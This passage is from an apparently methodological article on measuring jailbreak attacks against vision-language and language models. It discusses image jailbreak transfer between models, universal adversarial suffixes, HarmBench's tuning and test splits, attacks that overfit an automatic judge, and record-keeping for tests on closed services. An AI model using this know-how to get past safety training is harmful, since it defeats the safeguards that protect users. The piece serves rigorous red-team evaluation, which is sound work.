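Jailbreak images showed some transfer between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical weights and one received extra training data, the harmfulness score on the model that was not attacked rose from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. An image made on an early checkpoint lost most of its effect after two more passes through the same training data. The score fell to about 40%, close to the 30% measured without an attack. A modest update to a closed service could therefore also make a jailbreak image stop working.

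In a final test, Schaeffer and colleagues took nine models that differed in one detail of training, attacked eight and tested the attack on the ninth. Transfer was nearly complete, except to a model trained in two stages instead of one. The held-out model was about as similar to the surrogates as a victim can be, and someone attacking a commercial model wouldn't have eight surrogates that similar to it.

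These failures don't contradict M-Attack's 90%. M-Attack changes how a model describes an image, and a CLIP surrogate may share much of what determines that description with the victim. A jailbreak image has to change how the model responds to many different requests, which depends on more than the encoder. The jailbreak study also tested only open models, and Schaeffer's group says it isn't claiming that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. A paper should therefore state whether its attack changes image descriptions or jailbreaks the model before claiming that it "transfers to vision-language models".

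### Text attacks on language models

For text jailbreaks, "universal" can mean that an attack works on new requests or that it works on new models, and each claim needs its own held-out test. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) tested both. Transfer among 13 open models was inconsistent, but most attacks optimised on models whose safety training consisted of fine-tuning on examples also worked on unsafe requests from five new domains. Models trained on people's preferences between answers were very hard to jailbreak even with full access, so a low transfer rate to them is weak evidence about transfer.

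*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) built the split between requests into a benchmark. Researchers may tune on 100 harmful behaviours and must test on 410 others. They may not tune on close paraphrases of the test behaviours. In a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models, every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. Success rates were similar within a model family and very different between families, so testing on several sizes of one model adds little to testing on one.

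*HarmBench* doesn't separate models in the same way. Its main transfer attack was optimised on two Llama 2 models and two Vicuna models, so results on those four don't measure transfer and don't belong in any transfer average.

Later work treats transfer as common but poorly understood. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) write that adversarial suffixes often succeed on requests and models that were not used to optimise them. They identify three statistical properties that correlate strongly with success. Their finding is compatible with the inconsistent results of 2024, but someone using a particular model needs the success rate for that model.

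Attacks can also overfit to the judge. Some earlier work used the same automatic judge to improve an attack and to score it, so Mazeika and colleagues provide one judge for tuning and another for the final test. The tuning judge agrees with human labels 88.6% of the time, and the test judge 93.2%. The two aren't fully independent. On roughly 600 answers, they share 26 of the test judge's 41 errors, when about four would overlap if their errors were unrelated. An attack that exploits the tuning judge's mistakes could therefore still benefit from the test judge's.

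### What to record

For a closed victim, the paper should give the exact model version if the company publishes one, the dates of testing, and whether the researcher used the public app or the API. The researcher should alternate between the new attack and the baseline over the same days, so that an update affects both. Sending a small fixed set of clean and adversarial inputs at the start and end of testing also helps, because a clear change in the answers shows that the victim has changed.

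The freeze-then-test rule applies to closed systems too, but it relies on the researcher's log, because the service won't reveal how often they tried. The log should cover every earlier version of the attack that anyone on the team sent to the service, including informal trials in a chat window. The number of attempts per input matters as well, because many services give varying answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

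$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 20%, five attempts give 67%. Both figures can be useful, but only if the paper says which one it reports.

A paper should count refusals and technical errors separately. Suppose 100 inputs produce 42 successes, 18 failures, 30 refusals and 10 errors. The success rate is 42% of all inputs, 47% if errors are excluded, and 70% if refusals are excluded too. For a jailbreak, a refusal is a failed attack. For a misleading picture, it is less clear whether a refusal counts as a failure, so the paper should choose the rule before testing. Answer settings also affect the results. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of an answer could change measured success by up to 30% under an older scoring rule.

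The judge's version belongs in the record for the same reasons as the victim's. *HarmBench* uses an open judge because a closed one can change without warning or disappear within a year. Its error rates are important when success is rare. If the judge recognises a share $s$ of real successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failures, the measured rate $m$ and the true rate $p$ are related by

$$m = s\,p + f(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

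If a judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures, an attack with a true success rate of 2% will have a measured rate of 11.6%. To estimate $s$ and $f$, people should label a random sample of answers without knowing which attack produced them. The sample should include every victim and every attack, because a judge that labels plain refusals accurately may do badly on vague answers.
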